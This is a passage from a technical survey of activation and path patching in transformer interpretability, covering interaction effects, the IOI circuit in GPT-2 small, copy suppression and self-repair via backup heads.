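Definitions also differ in where they count the interaction. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) define the direct effect as Y(e) − Y(b, M(e)) and the indirect effect as Y(e) − Y(e, M(b)). Each of these includes the interaction, so their sum counts it twice, while the sum of Pearl's two effects leaves it out. In Case 3, where the total loss was 4.05, Pearl's definitions give losses of 1.76 and 3.05, which sum to 4.81. Geiger and colleagues' definitions give 1.00 and 2.28, which sum to 3.28. Adding Pearl's direct effect to Geiger and colleagues' indirect effect gives the total. Tanyel and Ayvaz's subtraction does this addition implicitly, and the astronomy study's mediated fraction also includes the interaction.

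The three routes into a head don't contribute additively either. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, tested each route separately for two induction heads in a two-layer transformer without MLPs, using what they describe as a deterministic version of Pearl's path-specific effect. For each route, they kept only the information it needs under a simple account of induction and replaced the rest with activations from unrelated text. The values and queries kept only the token's own embedding, and the keys kept only the output of the head that marks the previous token. A score of 100% means the model's loss did not change on any token, and 0% means the result was as bad as when both induction heads were fed entirely from unrelated text.

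The scores were 64.1% for the values, 48.7% for the queries and about 53% for the keys. The score was 28.2% when Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues replaced activations on all three routes at once. The three separate shortfalls from 100% sum to about 134%, but the joint shortfall is 72%. Part of this gap may arise because the metric averages absolute changes in loss, so opposite changes can cancel in the joint test but not across separate tests. The simple account was also incomplete. Keeping what the first-layer heads read at the token itself raised the value score to 86.2% and the query score to 72.6%. A similar change raised the key score to only 55.8%, so the keys depended on information from earlier tokens.

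### Noising, denoising and interaction

Interaction also affects ordinary activation patching, in which researchers freeze nothing. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that it accounts for the difference between noising and denoising. In their analysis, the treatment is the switch from a corrupted prompt to a clean one, and the mediator M is the output of one component, such as a head. The rest of the residual stream at that point bypasses the component. Two quantities matter:

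PIE = Y(corrupted, M(clean)) − Y(corrupted)

NIE = Y(clean) − Y(clean, M(corrupted))

PIE, the pure indirect effect, is what denoising measures. It is the same quantity that Pearl called the natural indirect effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow a later convention and use that name, abbreviated NIE, for what noising measures. The two differ by the interaction between the component and its bypass:

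NIE = PIE + INT

INT = Y(clean) − Y(corrupted, M(clean)) − Y(clean, M(corrupted)) + Y(corrupted)

The total effect is the sum of PIE, INT and the pure direct effect, Y(clean, M(corrupted)) − Y(corrupted).

Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference between noising and denoising with logic gates. Suppose the output is 1 if two components A and B are both clean, and 0 otherwise. Denoising A alone has no effect because B is still corrupted, but noising A alone changes the output to 0. PIE is therefore 0, NIE is 1 and INT is +1. If one clean component is enough to make the output 1, PIE is 1, NIE is 0 and INT is −1. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend noising for finding components that depend on one another and denoising for finding redundant ones.

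Attention scores often behave like the first gate, because each score is the product of a query and a key. In the toy head, one component could supply the query strength and another the key difference, making the score gap g their product. If both are zero in the corrupted run, restoring only one leaves g at zero and the head's output at 0. Removing either one from a clean run with g = 2 lowers the output by 3.05. Each component then has a PIE of 0 and an NIE of 3.05.

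The size of the interaction depends on how far the two prompts move the activations and how strongly the rest of the model bends between them. Let δ_M be the change in the component's output between the prompts, and δ_B the change in its bypass. Then

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the residual stream, averaged over the region between the four runs. To derive this, let g(s, t) now be the metric after the component has moved a fraction s of the way from its corrupted to its clean value, and the bypass a fraction t. Noising measures g(1, 1) − g(0, 1), and denoising measures g(1, 0) − g(0, 0). Their difference is the integral of the mixed second derivative of g over all s and t from 0 to 1, which gives the formula. It follows that

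|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · (largest curvature in the region)

The interaction is zero if either the component or its bypass doesn't change, or if the metric is a linear function of the stream plus a constant. Measurements on six heads agreed with the formula. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved each head's patched output from its clean to its corrupted value, the size of INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

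The formula also predicts that similar prompts should produce little interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all attention heads by mean NIE and by mean PIE and computed the rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders match. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 on subject-verb agreement, where the two prompts differ in a single word. On IOI, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when the corrupted prompt used three unrelated names. Correlations were lower still in larger models, such as 0.15 for IOI in GPT-2 medium. The lowest was 0.10, for GPT-2 XL on Greater-Than, a task in which the model must complete a date range with a later year. At that level, noising and denoising give almost unrelated rankings of the heads.

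Transformers compiled from programs with Tracr mostly lack this problem. In 99 of 129 such models from an interpretability benchmark, INT was below 10⁻⁵ for every component and input pair. Tracr stores each program variable in its own subspace of the residual stream, so most operations never combine the patched variable with another variable that the corruption changes. A method that works well on these models may therefore fail on trained ones.

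### Interaction in the IOI circuit

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the effect of each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads on the logit difference, using 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts. Each corrupted prompt contained three unrelated names. The table lists some of the mean effects.

| Head | Role | Denoising (PIE) | Noising (NIE) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 |
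| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.214 | 1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.082 | 1.062 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | 0.365 |

Head 9.9 has the largest denoising effect but ranks only twelfth by noising, which lowers the logit difference by 0.294. Head 9.6 ranks second by denoising and 142nd by noising, and its negative NIE means that the model does slightly better without it. In both cases the rest of the model, running on the clean prompt, makes up for most or all of the loss. These effects are averages and vary widely across prompt pairs. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the standard deviation of PIE is larger than its mean.

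The heads that detect the repeated name show the opposite pattern, with almost no denoising effect and a large noising effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the corrupted prompt contains no repeated name, so these heads have nothing to detect. Another reason for the small denoising effect is probably that the S-inhibition heads act by redirecting the name movers' attention, and the corrupted prompt generally contains neither of the clean prompt's names. The name movers then have no correct name to copy, wherever they attend. Similarly, inserting a new pattern had no effect on the head whose values were all 0.

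Ranking heads by PIE thus does not fix the weaknesses of NIE. NIE puts all nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads in the top 26, while PIE puts only one of them there. However, NIE ranks several backup heads too low. Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting the interaction rather than trying to eliminate it. They follow *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (2015), in which Ikram and VanderWeele argued that such terms can have their own meaning in medicine.

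#### Two kinds of backup head

A negative INT might seem to identify a backup, since it means that the head matters less when the rest of the model is working normally. To check this, Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared each backup head's noising effect with and without the three name movers. The change is a cross-interaction, a term for two components or groups:

effect of ablating both = effect of A + effect of B + cross-interaction

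The INT of a single head doesn't show whether it will replace another one. Heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 resemble name movers and have a negative INT, but their cross-interaction with the name movers is at most 0.02 in size, so they contribute about the same whether or not the name movers are present. Other backup heads change their contribution when the name movers are absent. The effect of head 10.2 grows from 0.05 to 0.31, and that of head 11.2 goes from −0.36, which hurts the task, to +0.24. Head 10.6 has a negative INT and also shows a modest increase of 0.10.

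This doesn't contradict the original labels. Wang and colleagues chose their backup heads by the size of each head's direct effect on the logits after the name movers were removed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the candidate head and let everything after it respond. A head could write more to the logits once the name movers are gone, yet removing it could affect the output no more than before if later components offset the change.

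#### Groups of heads

Cross-interactions also explain why ablating more heads can lower the logit difference less. Replacing the outputs of the 26 circuit heads with those from the corrupted prompts lowered it by 4.75, and doing the same to the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. Replacing all 144 lowered it by only 3.68 because the cross-interaction was −2.52. The heads outside the circuit raise the logit difference when the circuit is intact and push the output towards the wrong name when the circuit is ablated. Studies often measure how complete a circuit is by ablating everything outside it, which shows only the first effect.

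The sign of a cross-interaction doesn't identify a mechanism either. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate token, induction or previous token head have a negative cross-interaction, because ablating one head makes the other less useful. All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head with a negative name mover have a positive cross-interaction, because ablating the S-inhibition head makes the negative name mover less harmful. For example, ablating head 8.6 reduces the harm done by each negative name mover by about half.

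### What freezing removes from the interaction

Vaidyanathan and colleagues recompute all later attention in every run, so their interaction terms combine the effects of every nonlinearity after the patched component. The study doesn't isolate the share that comes from changes in attention patterns. For head 9.9, we can't tell from these numbers how much of the −2.281 comes from later heads attending elsewhere and how much comes from MLPs or normalisation.

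The curvature formula shows which sources of interaction freezing can remove. The proof lists the nonlinear steps in a transformer. Those in attention are the products of queries and keys, the softmax, and the products of attention weights and values. Freezing the patterns at one common set of values removes all three. The MLP activation functions and the rescaling in layer normalisation remain. If the researcher also freezes the normalisation scales and the MLP outputs at common values, every interaction is exactly zero.

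The interactions that remain with frozen patterns may be substantial. On Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated early MLPs singly and in pairs. Ablating the layer 1 MLP degraded performance by 0.374 and ablating the layer 2 MLP degraded it by 0.517, but ablating both degraded it by 1.107, about 0.22 more than the sum. Some of this excess could still arise in later attention heads, which could still change in response to the ablations.

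Freezing also doesn't by itself make noising and denoising agree, because their base runs use different prompts and the frozen patterns usually come from the base run. Suppose a patch changes the value at one token by 2, and a later head gives that token a weight of 0.88 on the clean prompt and 0.5 on the corrupted one. The measured effect is 1.76 in noising and 1 in denoising, even if the rest of the model is linear. The two agree only if both use the same patterns, and then at least one of them uses patterns from a prompt other than that of its base run.

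A researcher could estimate how much of INT comes from attention patterns by computing it twice, once with recomputed patterns and once with one set of patterns frozen in all four runs. The difference would depend somewhat on which set was frozen. It would also need careful interpretation for heads such as 8.6, whose noising effect is almost entirely interaction. This head acts mainly on the name movers' queries, so freezing the patterns would remove most of its effect along with the interaction.

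## What path patching holds fixed and what its results mean

When every attention pattern is frozen, the S-inhibition heads appear to do almost nothing, because they act by changing where the name movers attend. Wang and colleagues still found them with path patching, which freezes nearly all of the model's attention heads. Path patching can detect them because it freezes heads only while measuring how the sender changes the receiver's input, then recomputes the receiver and all later heads.

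### The four forward passes

Wang and colleagues choose an attention head as the sender. The receiver is either the query, key or value input of one or more later heads, or the final state of the residual stream, from which the model computes its logits. The base prompt is an IOI sentence, and the source prompt uses the same template with three unrelated names.

1. In pass A, the researcher runs the source prompt and saves all activations.
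2. Pass B is the base run, and the researcher saves its activations too.
3. In pass C, the researcher runs the base prompt again, gives the sender its output from pass A, and holds the whole output of every other head at its value from pass B. The model recomputes MLPs and layer normalisation. The researcher saves the query, key or value that the receiver would compute from the resulting residual stream.
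4. In pass D, the researcher runs the base prompt once more and inserts the saved query, key or value into the receiver. The model recomputes everything that depends on it, including the receiver's attention pattern and all later heads.

The score is the change in logit difference between the base run and pass D, averaged over more than 200 pairs of prompts. The sender has its normal output again in pass D, so the edit can affect the answer only through the receiver. The same passes A and B work for every sender, so each additional sender requires two more runs.

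Pass C freezes both the other heads' attention patterns and what those heads copy. Freezing the copied content matters a lot for senders at earlier tokens. For example, a duplicate token head writes at the second "John", while the model computes the name movers' queries at the last token. Only a head can move information between the two positions, and pass C holds every other head's output constant, so the score for this pair is exactly zero. If pass C froze only the patterns, the S-inhibition heads would still copy the altered content from "John" to the last token, and the score would generally not be zero.

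Geiger and colleagues write the procedure in a form that makes this choice explicit. They take a set of senders H, a set of receivers R and a set F of frozen variables. For a base prompt b and a source prompt s, each receiver gets the value

r* = the receiver's value on b, with H set to its values on s and F set to its values on b

The final run processes b with every receiver set to its r*. Geiger and colleagues call this a recursive interchange intervention, because the inserted value itself comes from a run with an intervention. In Wang and colleagues' version, F contains the outputs of all heads except the sender. Other choices of F admit other routes:

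| Frozen set F | Routes from sender to receiver that count |
|---|---|
| All other heads and all MLPs | The residual stream alone |
| All other heads | The residual stream and MLPs |
| Attention patterns only | The same, plus the values of heads in between |
| Nothing | Every route |

Papers describe their frozen set in different ways, sometimes loosely. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) describes freezing the non-targeted activations, which would include MLPs if taken literally. *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization* (2025) freezes all direct paths into the receiver and replaces the sender's activation with a mean. In *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations* (2024), the model recalculates its representations up to the receiver, which seems to match the last row of the table. Geiger and colleagues note that simpler path patching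 experiments leave F empty. The same path can have a score of zero under one of these definitions and a large score under another.

When path patching uses several receivers at once, the input inserted into a later receiver leaves out any influence of the earlier ones. Of the three name movers, 9.6 and 9.9 are in layer 9 and 10.0 is in layer 10. Pass C computes the query of 10.0 while 9.6 and 9.9 are frozen, and pass D inserts that query even though the outputs of 9.6 and 9.9 have changed by then.

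### How the S-inhibition heads turned up

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the logits. With the final residual stream as receiver, patching head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 greatly reduced the logit difference, and patching head 10.7 or 11.10 greatly increased it. They then looked for heads that influence the first three, which are the name movers.

Wang and colleagues tested only the queries. To check what the name movers copy, they took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP, multiplied it by the head's value and output matrices, and converted the result to logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time for all three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Since the values seemed to carry plain copies of the names, they did not study the values further. They also expected the keys at "Mary" to hold little information about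 the task, because the name comes so early in the sentence. These are sensible reasons to start with the queries, but they leave the routes through the keys and values unmeasured.

Patching any one of the four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) into the name movers' queries significantly reduced the logit difference. When Wang and colleagues patched all four together, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John".

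Freezing the name movers' attention patterns in pass D would have hidden this result. A head uses its query only to compute its pattern, so with the pattern fixed at A0 and the values unchanged at V0, the head outputs A0·V0 whatever query the researcher inserts. Every later component then receives its usual input, so pass D reproduces the base run and the score is exactly zero for any sender. The same holds for an edit to the receiver's keys.

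Pass D changes the receiver's values but not its queries or keys, so the head still computes its base-run pattern, and freezing that pattern changes nothing. If an edit reaches both the query and the value, as could happen in Case 3 of the toy head, the two separate scores leave out the interaction between the new pattern and the new value.

Later attention patterns can still matter when the edit is to a value. Wang and colleagues traced one step back from the S-inhibition heads and found that these heads' values were their most important input. Two duplicate token heads and two induction heads affected the answer through those values. If a researcher froze all patterns in pass D, the S-inhibition heads would still copy altered content to the last token, but the name movers could not respond by attending elsewhere. Most of the score would probably disappear.

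The same sender can also help through one input and hurt through another. Heads 0.1 and 3.0, the duplicate token heads, help through the S-inhibition heads' values but seem to have the opposite effect through their keys. Heads 5.8, 5.9 and 0.10 support the correct answer through the keys. The S-inhibition heads' queries showed no significant effect. For the induction heads, Wang and colleagues patched the keys at the token after the first "John" and found heads 2.2 and 4.11, which mark each token with the one before it. In all of these cases, a single score for each sender and receiver would not have shown which input mattered.

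Pass D also includes changes in the heads after the receiver. Based on McDougall and colleagues' description of head 10.7, it should attend more to "John" and lower that token's logit when the name movers shift towards "John". The measured drop would then understate how much the name movers changed. To separate the two effects, a researcher could let the name movers recompute their patterns in pass D and freeze only the heads after them.

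### The same procedure in other models

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) repeated these steps on GPT-2 medium. It found three inhibition heads, 12.3, 13.4 and 13.14, by patching into the queries of the model's mover heads, and found induction and duplicate token heads by patching into the values of the inhibition heads. So the larger model seems to direct attention on this task in much the same way.

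*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) uses separate names for patching the two kinds of receiver. In V-patching, the researchers replace the receiver's value input to test whether it reads information that the sender wrote at the attended position. In Q-patching, they replace its query input to test whether the sender shapes its attention pattern. They scored all 672 heads as possible senders over 100 prompts in each of five stages and kept the strongest, and the resulting 38 heads were enough to recover most of the behaviour. This method separates the heads that supply content from those that select it. Senders that select content would have scored zero if the receiver's attention pattern had been frozen.

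Separate receivers are harder to define in many recent models because several query heads share one set of keys and values, so patching one head's keys also changes the keys of the other heads in its group. In the vision-language model in *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), four query heads share each set of keys. The paper patches one head's attention without changing the keys of the other three, and its value patch keeps the head's own attention weights. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) avoids the problem by replacing each query head's output before the output matrix. This isolates the head, but the score no longer shows whether attention or content changed.

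### The two signals, measured with ordinary patching

After finding the S-inhibition heads, Wang and colleagues examined what these heads tell the name movers to avoid. The heads could pass on the repeated name itself (a token signal) or the place where it first occurred (a position signal). To separate the two, Wang and colleagues built source sentences in which each signal was intact or altered. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", they used three changes:

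- Replacing the names with random ones in the same positions keeps the position signal but makes the token signal irrelevant.
- Swapping the first two names, so that the sentence starts "When John and Mary", keeps the token signal but inverts the position signal.
- Making Mary the giver, so that she is the repeated name, inverts both signals.

By combining these changes they obtained all six cases below. In each case they replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs and measured the logit difference.

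| Token signal | Position signal intact | Position signal inverted |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

They summarised the results as

logit difference ≈ 2.31·position + 0.99·token

where an intact signal counts as 1, an inverted one as −1 and a random token signal as 0. Position thus counts for more than twice as much as the name. Under the formula, inverting the position signal should always cost 4.62. The measured costs are 4.54, 4.41 and 4.93, depending on the token signal, so the two signals act almost independently on these prompts. The formula is a little low in all six cases, by 0.14 to 0.45. A constant of about 0.28 would remove much of the error, and might reflect a preference for the correct name that doesn't depend on either signal.

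For this experiment, Wang and colleagues overwrote the S-inhibition heads' full outputs and recomputed the rest of the model instead of using path patching, because later backup and negative name movers depend on earlier heads from the same classes. Path patching would ignore these dependencies. For instance, if the receivers were the queries of all such heads, the query of negative name mover 11.10 would be computed with head 9.9 frozen, so it would not reflect 9.9's new output.

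The coefficients 2.31 and 0.99 are therefore total effects of the S-inhibition heads' outputs under recomputed patterns. They include the responses of negative and backup name movers, so they do not measure the link from the S-inhibition heads to the three name movers by itself.

Wang and colleagues also traced where the position signal comes from. They patched in the induction and duplicate token heads' outputs from sentences with altered positions, which caused at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads. Using sentences with a different repeated name in the same positions caused less than 8%, so the token signal must come mostly from elsewhere. The position signal seems to be relative, because lengthening the start of the source sentences without changing the distance between the name's two occurrences barely affected the logit difference, which was 3.56 before patching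 and 3.57 after. They did not determine exactly how the heads encode either signal. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* later presented methods for finding low-dimensional features that provably cause a head's attention pattern.

### Giving every path its own copy

The first form of path patching handles one sender and one set of receivers. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended it to any set of paths from the input to the output. Paths share components, and if the network computes a head's output only once, a researcher cannot change that output on one path and keep it on another. Their method therefore rewrites the network so that each component has a separate copy for each place its output goes.

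Their example has two layers, f₀ and f₁, each with a connection that bypasses it:

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x occurs four times, once for each path. After copying, each occurrence is a separate variable:

G(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

To patch only the path through f₀ and then f₁, the researcher changes x₃ and keeps the other three fixed. Suppose f₀ doubles its input, f₁ squares it, the base input is 1 and the replacement is 0. The base output is 9 + 2 + 1 = 12. Changing x₃ to 0 reduces the output to 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so the path has an effect of 8. Ordinary patching of f₀ also changes x₁ and gives an effect of 10, because f₀ contributes to the output directly as well as through f₁.

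In path patching, each transformer head's queries, keys and values get their own copies of everything upstream. The head computes its attention pattern from the inputs on its query and key paths, which can come from a mixture of prompts. If all of those paths carry the base prompt, the pattern is the same as in the base run. The list of changed paths therefore determines how the pattern is computed, so no separate rule about freezing it is needed.

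Wang and colleagues corrupt the path they suspect is important and look for a large change in the answer, whereas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues corrupt all the paths they believe are unimportant and check that the answer changes little. Both tests can miss components when a model has redundant ones. If five identical heads decide the answer by majority vote, corrupting any one of them has no effect, so the first test misses all five if it corrupts them one at a time. In the second test, any three of the heads pass as a complete explanation, and the other two go unnoticed. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore treat a good score as evidence that the chosen paths are sufficient, not that they are the only ones.

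Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this format to study two induction heads. The additions that improved the separate query, key and value scores raised the joint score from 28.2% to 48.6%, and allowing queries and keys to use a window of three recent tokens raised it to 55.2%. Letting the keys of head 1.5 receive information about any earlier token then raised it to 73.5%. They had noticed that this head also attends to names and other tokens that tend to recur, whether or not the context matches. They could find this second attention behaviour because the test let the attention pattern depend on the key paths.

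### Edge scores in automated circuit discovery

Tracing a circuit by hand means deciding at every step which receivers to test next. Automated methods instead treat the model as a graph and score its edges. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) takes attention heads and MLPs as the nodes, with an edge wherever the output of one can contribute to the input of another. A circuit is a small part of this graph responsible for a behaviour. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) defines an edge as an additive contribution that the residual stream carries from one component to another. *APP* (2025) notes that the nodes may also be individual queries, keys and values.

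The graph is dense. A head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small can receive contributions from 108 earlier heads, 9 MLPs and the embedding. Counting its query, key and value inputs separately gives 354 edges into that head.

Since the residual stream is a sum, patching one edge needs only a subtraction and an addition. The receiver's new input is

x_receiver − sender's base output + sender's source output

and every other component that reads from the sender still gets the base output. The receiver recomputes its output from this input, and the rest of the model responds as usual. ACDC, an automated method by Conmy and colleagues, works backwards through the graph, patches edges in this way and removes those that change the output too little. Faster methods estimate the same change from gradients.

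An edge score measures how much the answer changes when one message to one receiver changes. A score from Wang and colleagues' procedure differs, even for the same two heads, because MLPs between the sender and the receiver can respond and pass the change on. In an edge graph, each MLP is its own node, so a route through it consists of two other edges.

Neither kind of score shows which route the effect takes after the receiver. A large score for the edge from A to B could come from B's direct contribution to the logits or from its influence on any later component. Two high-scoring edges therefore do not establish a strong path. Head B might use A's output to compute one thing that later heads read, while head C reads something else that B writes. The edges from A to B and from B to C would both score highly, yet nothing would pass from A through B to C. Chen, Yang and colleagues similarly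 argue that ablating components one at a time loses the causal dependencies between connected ones, and they propose extracting linear chains of components instead.

### Isolating Path Effects

Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, score whole paths from the input to the logits. Their method, Isolating Path Effects, sends a change along one path and keeps every component off the path from responding. For a path from a through b and c to the logits, it computes

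Δa = f_a(x′_a) − f_a(x_a)

Δb = f_b(x_b + Δa) − f_b(x_b)

Δc = f_c(x_c + Δb) − f_c(x_c)

where f is the function a component computes, x is its base-run input and x′ is the source input. To delete a path, the method sets Δa to minus the output of a. It adds the last change, Δc, to the final residual stream, applies the final normalisation and unembedding, and compares the output with that of the base run.

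Edge patching combines the effects that follow from a change to the receiver, while Isolating Path Effects separates them by path. Suppose changing the message from A to B lowers B's own contribution to the logit difference by 3, and a later head responds to the change in B by recovering 1. Edge patching gives the edge from A to B a score of 2. Isolating Path Effects reports a loss of 3 for the path from A through B to the logits and a gain of 1 for the longer path through the later head. The path scores are more useful for studying a particular route, but the edge score is closer to what the intact model would do after the edit.

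Brunello and colleagues don't separate a head's queries, keys and values. A change that reaches a head on the path can alter both its attention pattern and its content, so the path score includes both effects and their interaction. Heads on the path recompute their patterns, while all other heads keep their base-run outputs. The method can detect an S-inhibition head acting through a name mover, but the score doesn't show that the effect runs through attention.

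The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, so the method searches backwards from the logits and extends only partial paths whose effect exceeds a threshold. This assumes that a complete path contributes no more than the part already found, which can fail if, for example, a component's full output contains two opposing contributions that cancel. On the IOI task, the search recovered 97.5% of the nodes in Wang and colleagues' circuit but only 47.6% of its edges.

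Brunello and colleagues also entered the method in a 2025 competition based on a standard benchmark for finding circuits. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) describe the competition in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. The benchmark scores edges, so Brunello and colleagues gave each edge the sum of the scores of all paths that contain it. One measure is the circuit's performance ratio, where higher is better, and another is its distance from the full model, where lower is better. For IOI on GPT-2 small, path replacement had a performance ratio of 2.24 and a distance of 0.02, and ordinary edge patching had 2.30 and 0.02. On Qwen-2.5, a larger model, path replacement scored 0.35 and 0.57, not far from a random ranking at 0.28 and 0.72, while edge patching scored 1.21 and 0.49. Brunello and colleagues suspect that their search found too few edges in the larger model. The comparison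 is also indirect, because adding path scores discards the separation between routes that the method was designed to provide.

### What a score can support

Each of these scores depends on the source prompt. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues showed this with prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-", which GPT-2 small usually completes with another number. Adding noise to the input of head 5.6 lowered the probability of a number from 88.1% to 82.5%. Patching in the head's output from a prompt with a different number left the probability at 88.0%. The head may help the model recognise that a number is present, but patching cannot show this when both prompts contain a number.

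The choice of source prompts matters just as much on IOI. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked heads by ordinary noising, induction head 5.5 came second with source prompts that had three unrelated names. With source prompts that swapped the two names, neither 5.5 nor the other three induction heads made the top 26. A swap leaves a repeated name in the sentence, so patching changes less of the information in heads that detect repetition. Path patching from the swapped prompts would have the same limitation.

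A large path patching score supports a claim about one route on one kind of prompt. A small score is weaker evidence that the route doesn't matter, because another component may have compensated. The table shows how the claim depends on the sender, the receiver and how later attention is treated. All rows except the last assume that pass C freezes the other heads' whole outputs. If pass D also froze the receiver's whole output, every link into a head would score zero.

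| Sender and receiver | Patterns recomputed in the final run | All patterns frozen in the final run | Claim the recomputed score supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover to final residual stream | The head's own write and its effect through MLPs | The same score | The head itself writes for or against the answer |
| S-inhibition head to name movers' queries | Effect of the name movers' shifted attention, with later reactions | Exactly zero | The head steers where the name movers attend |
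| Previous token head to induction heads' keys | Effect of the induction heads' shifted attention | Exactly zero | The head helps the induction heads find their token |
| Duplicate token head to S-inhibition heads' values | Effect of altered content, mostly through the name movers' attention | Probably small | The S-inhibition heads pass on what the head wrote |
| Duplicate token head to name movers' queries | Exactly zero | Exactly zero | Any influence must pass through another head |
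| Any head to everything after it (ordinary patching) | Total effect | Effect through the residual stream, values and MLPs | The head matters on these prompts by some route |

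## Self-repair through changed attention

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, although the outputs of these heads favour the correct name more than those of any other heads. Later components made up for most of the loss, which is an example of self-repair.

If later heads repair the loss by attending to different tokens, freezing their attention patterns would prevent the repair, and the same knockout would look much more harmful. The evidence for this is good on the IOI task. In other models, much of the repair comes from MLPs and the final normalisation, which can still respond when attention patterns are frozen.

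### Backup heads and negative heads

When Wang and colleagues repeated their path patching in the damaged model, they found the eight backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these closely resemble name movers, two attend equally to "Mary" and "John" and copy both, one attends more to the first "John" and copies it, and one seems to follow the subjects of clauses and copies the second "John". A head that copies both names equally adds almost nothing to the logit difference, but it would increase the difference if its attention moved towards "Mary". By the interaction scores given earlier, though, two of the eight, 10.1 and 10.10, matter about as much with the name movers as without them.

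The negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, can contribute to self-repair by suppressing "Mary" less after the knockout, which raises the logit difference.

### Copy suppression

McDougall and colleagues use a mechanism they call copy suppression to explain why a negative head stops suppressing. In the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again because it has just occurred. At "and", head 10.7 detects this prediction, attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more probable.

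They checked both halves of the mechanism in the head's weights. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token makes it one of the ten whose logits the head lowers most. When they gave the head a query representing the prediction of a single token, that token received the highest attention score for 95.7% of the vocabulary.

Removing the prediction therefore removes both the attention and the suppression. On the IOI task, the name movers produce the prediction. McDougall and colleagues replaced the input that the negative heads receive from the name movers with activations from sentences containing three unrelated names. After this edit, attention to "Mary" exceeded attention to the first "John" by only 0.08 in head 10.7 and 0.0006 in head 11.10. A negative head that attends equally to both names lowers both logits by similar amounts, so it hardly affects the difference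 between them.

To measure how much of the repair this explains, they recorded each later head's direct contribution to the logit difference before the name movers were gone (x) and afterwards (y). The share of the repair due to head c is

share of c = (y_c − x_c) / Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ)

A head that goes from −1.5 to −0.5 counts as much as one that goes from 0 to 1. By this measure, the two negative heads account for 39% of the repair. The denominator is a net sum, so a head that gets worse after the ablation increases the shares of all the others. McDougall and colleagues plotted only attention heads, which suggests the 39% leaves out repair by MLPs and normalisation.

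Backup heads account for much of the rest, and their attention responds in the opposite direction.

| Head type | While the name movers predict "Mary" | After the name movers are gone | Why the logit difference rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Attends more to "Mary" and lowers its logit | Attends less to "Mary" | Less suppression |
| Backup | Attends less to "Mary" | Attends more to "Mary" and raises its logit | More copying |

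McDougall and colleagues found evidence for this contrast in the weights. They combined each name mover's output matrix with the query and key matrices of each later head, then tested the result on 141 names. When a name mover copies a name, that name tends to rank near the top for attention in the negative heads and near the bottom in the backup heads.

To find which part of the name movers' output matters, McDougall and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes close to isolating repair through attention patterns. They edited the outputs of the name movers and head 10.7 and inserted the changes only into the queries of later heads, with the normalisation scale frozen. Any change in a later head's output is therefore the dA·V0 term, which is shifted attention over the old values. For most backup heads, removing the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the logit of "Mary"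 made little difference to their response. These heads must respond to something else that the name movers write, which McDougall and colleagues could not identify.

Negative heads can also compensate for each other. If head 10.7 is ablated, the predicted token stays unsuppressed for longer, and head 11.10 attends to it and suppresses it more. Self-repair therefore doesn't always favour the correct answer.

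### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter member of DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts from the Counterfact dataset, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced the last-token output of one whole attention or MLP layer with its output on other prompts, using 15 replacements. They measured the logit of the model's top answer relative to the mean of all logits.

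For most layers and prompts, ablating a layer lowered this logit by less than the layer's direct effect. One would expect a drop at least that large, since the ablation could also break later components. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more than usual. McGrath and colleagues named the effect after the Hydra, the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off.

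They measured the repair by adding up the changes in everything after the ablated layer:

compensation = Σ ΔDE(later attention layers) + Σ ΔDE(later MLPs)

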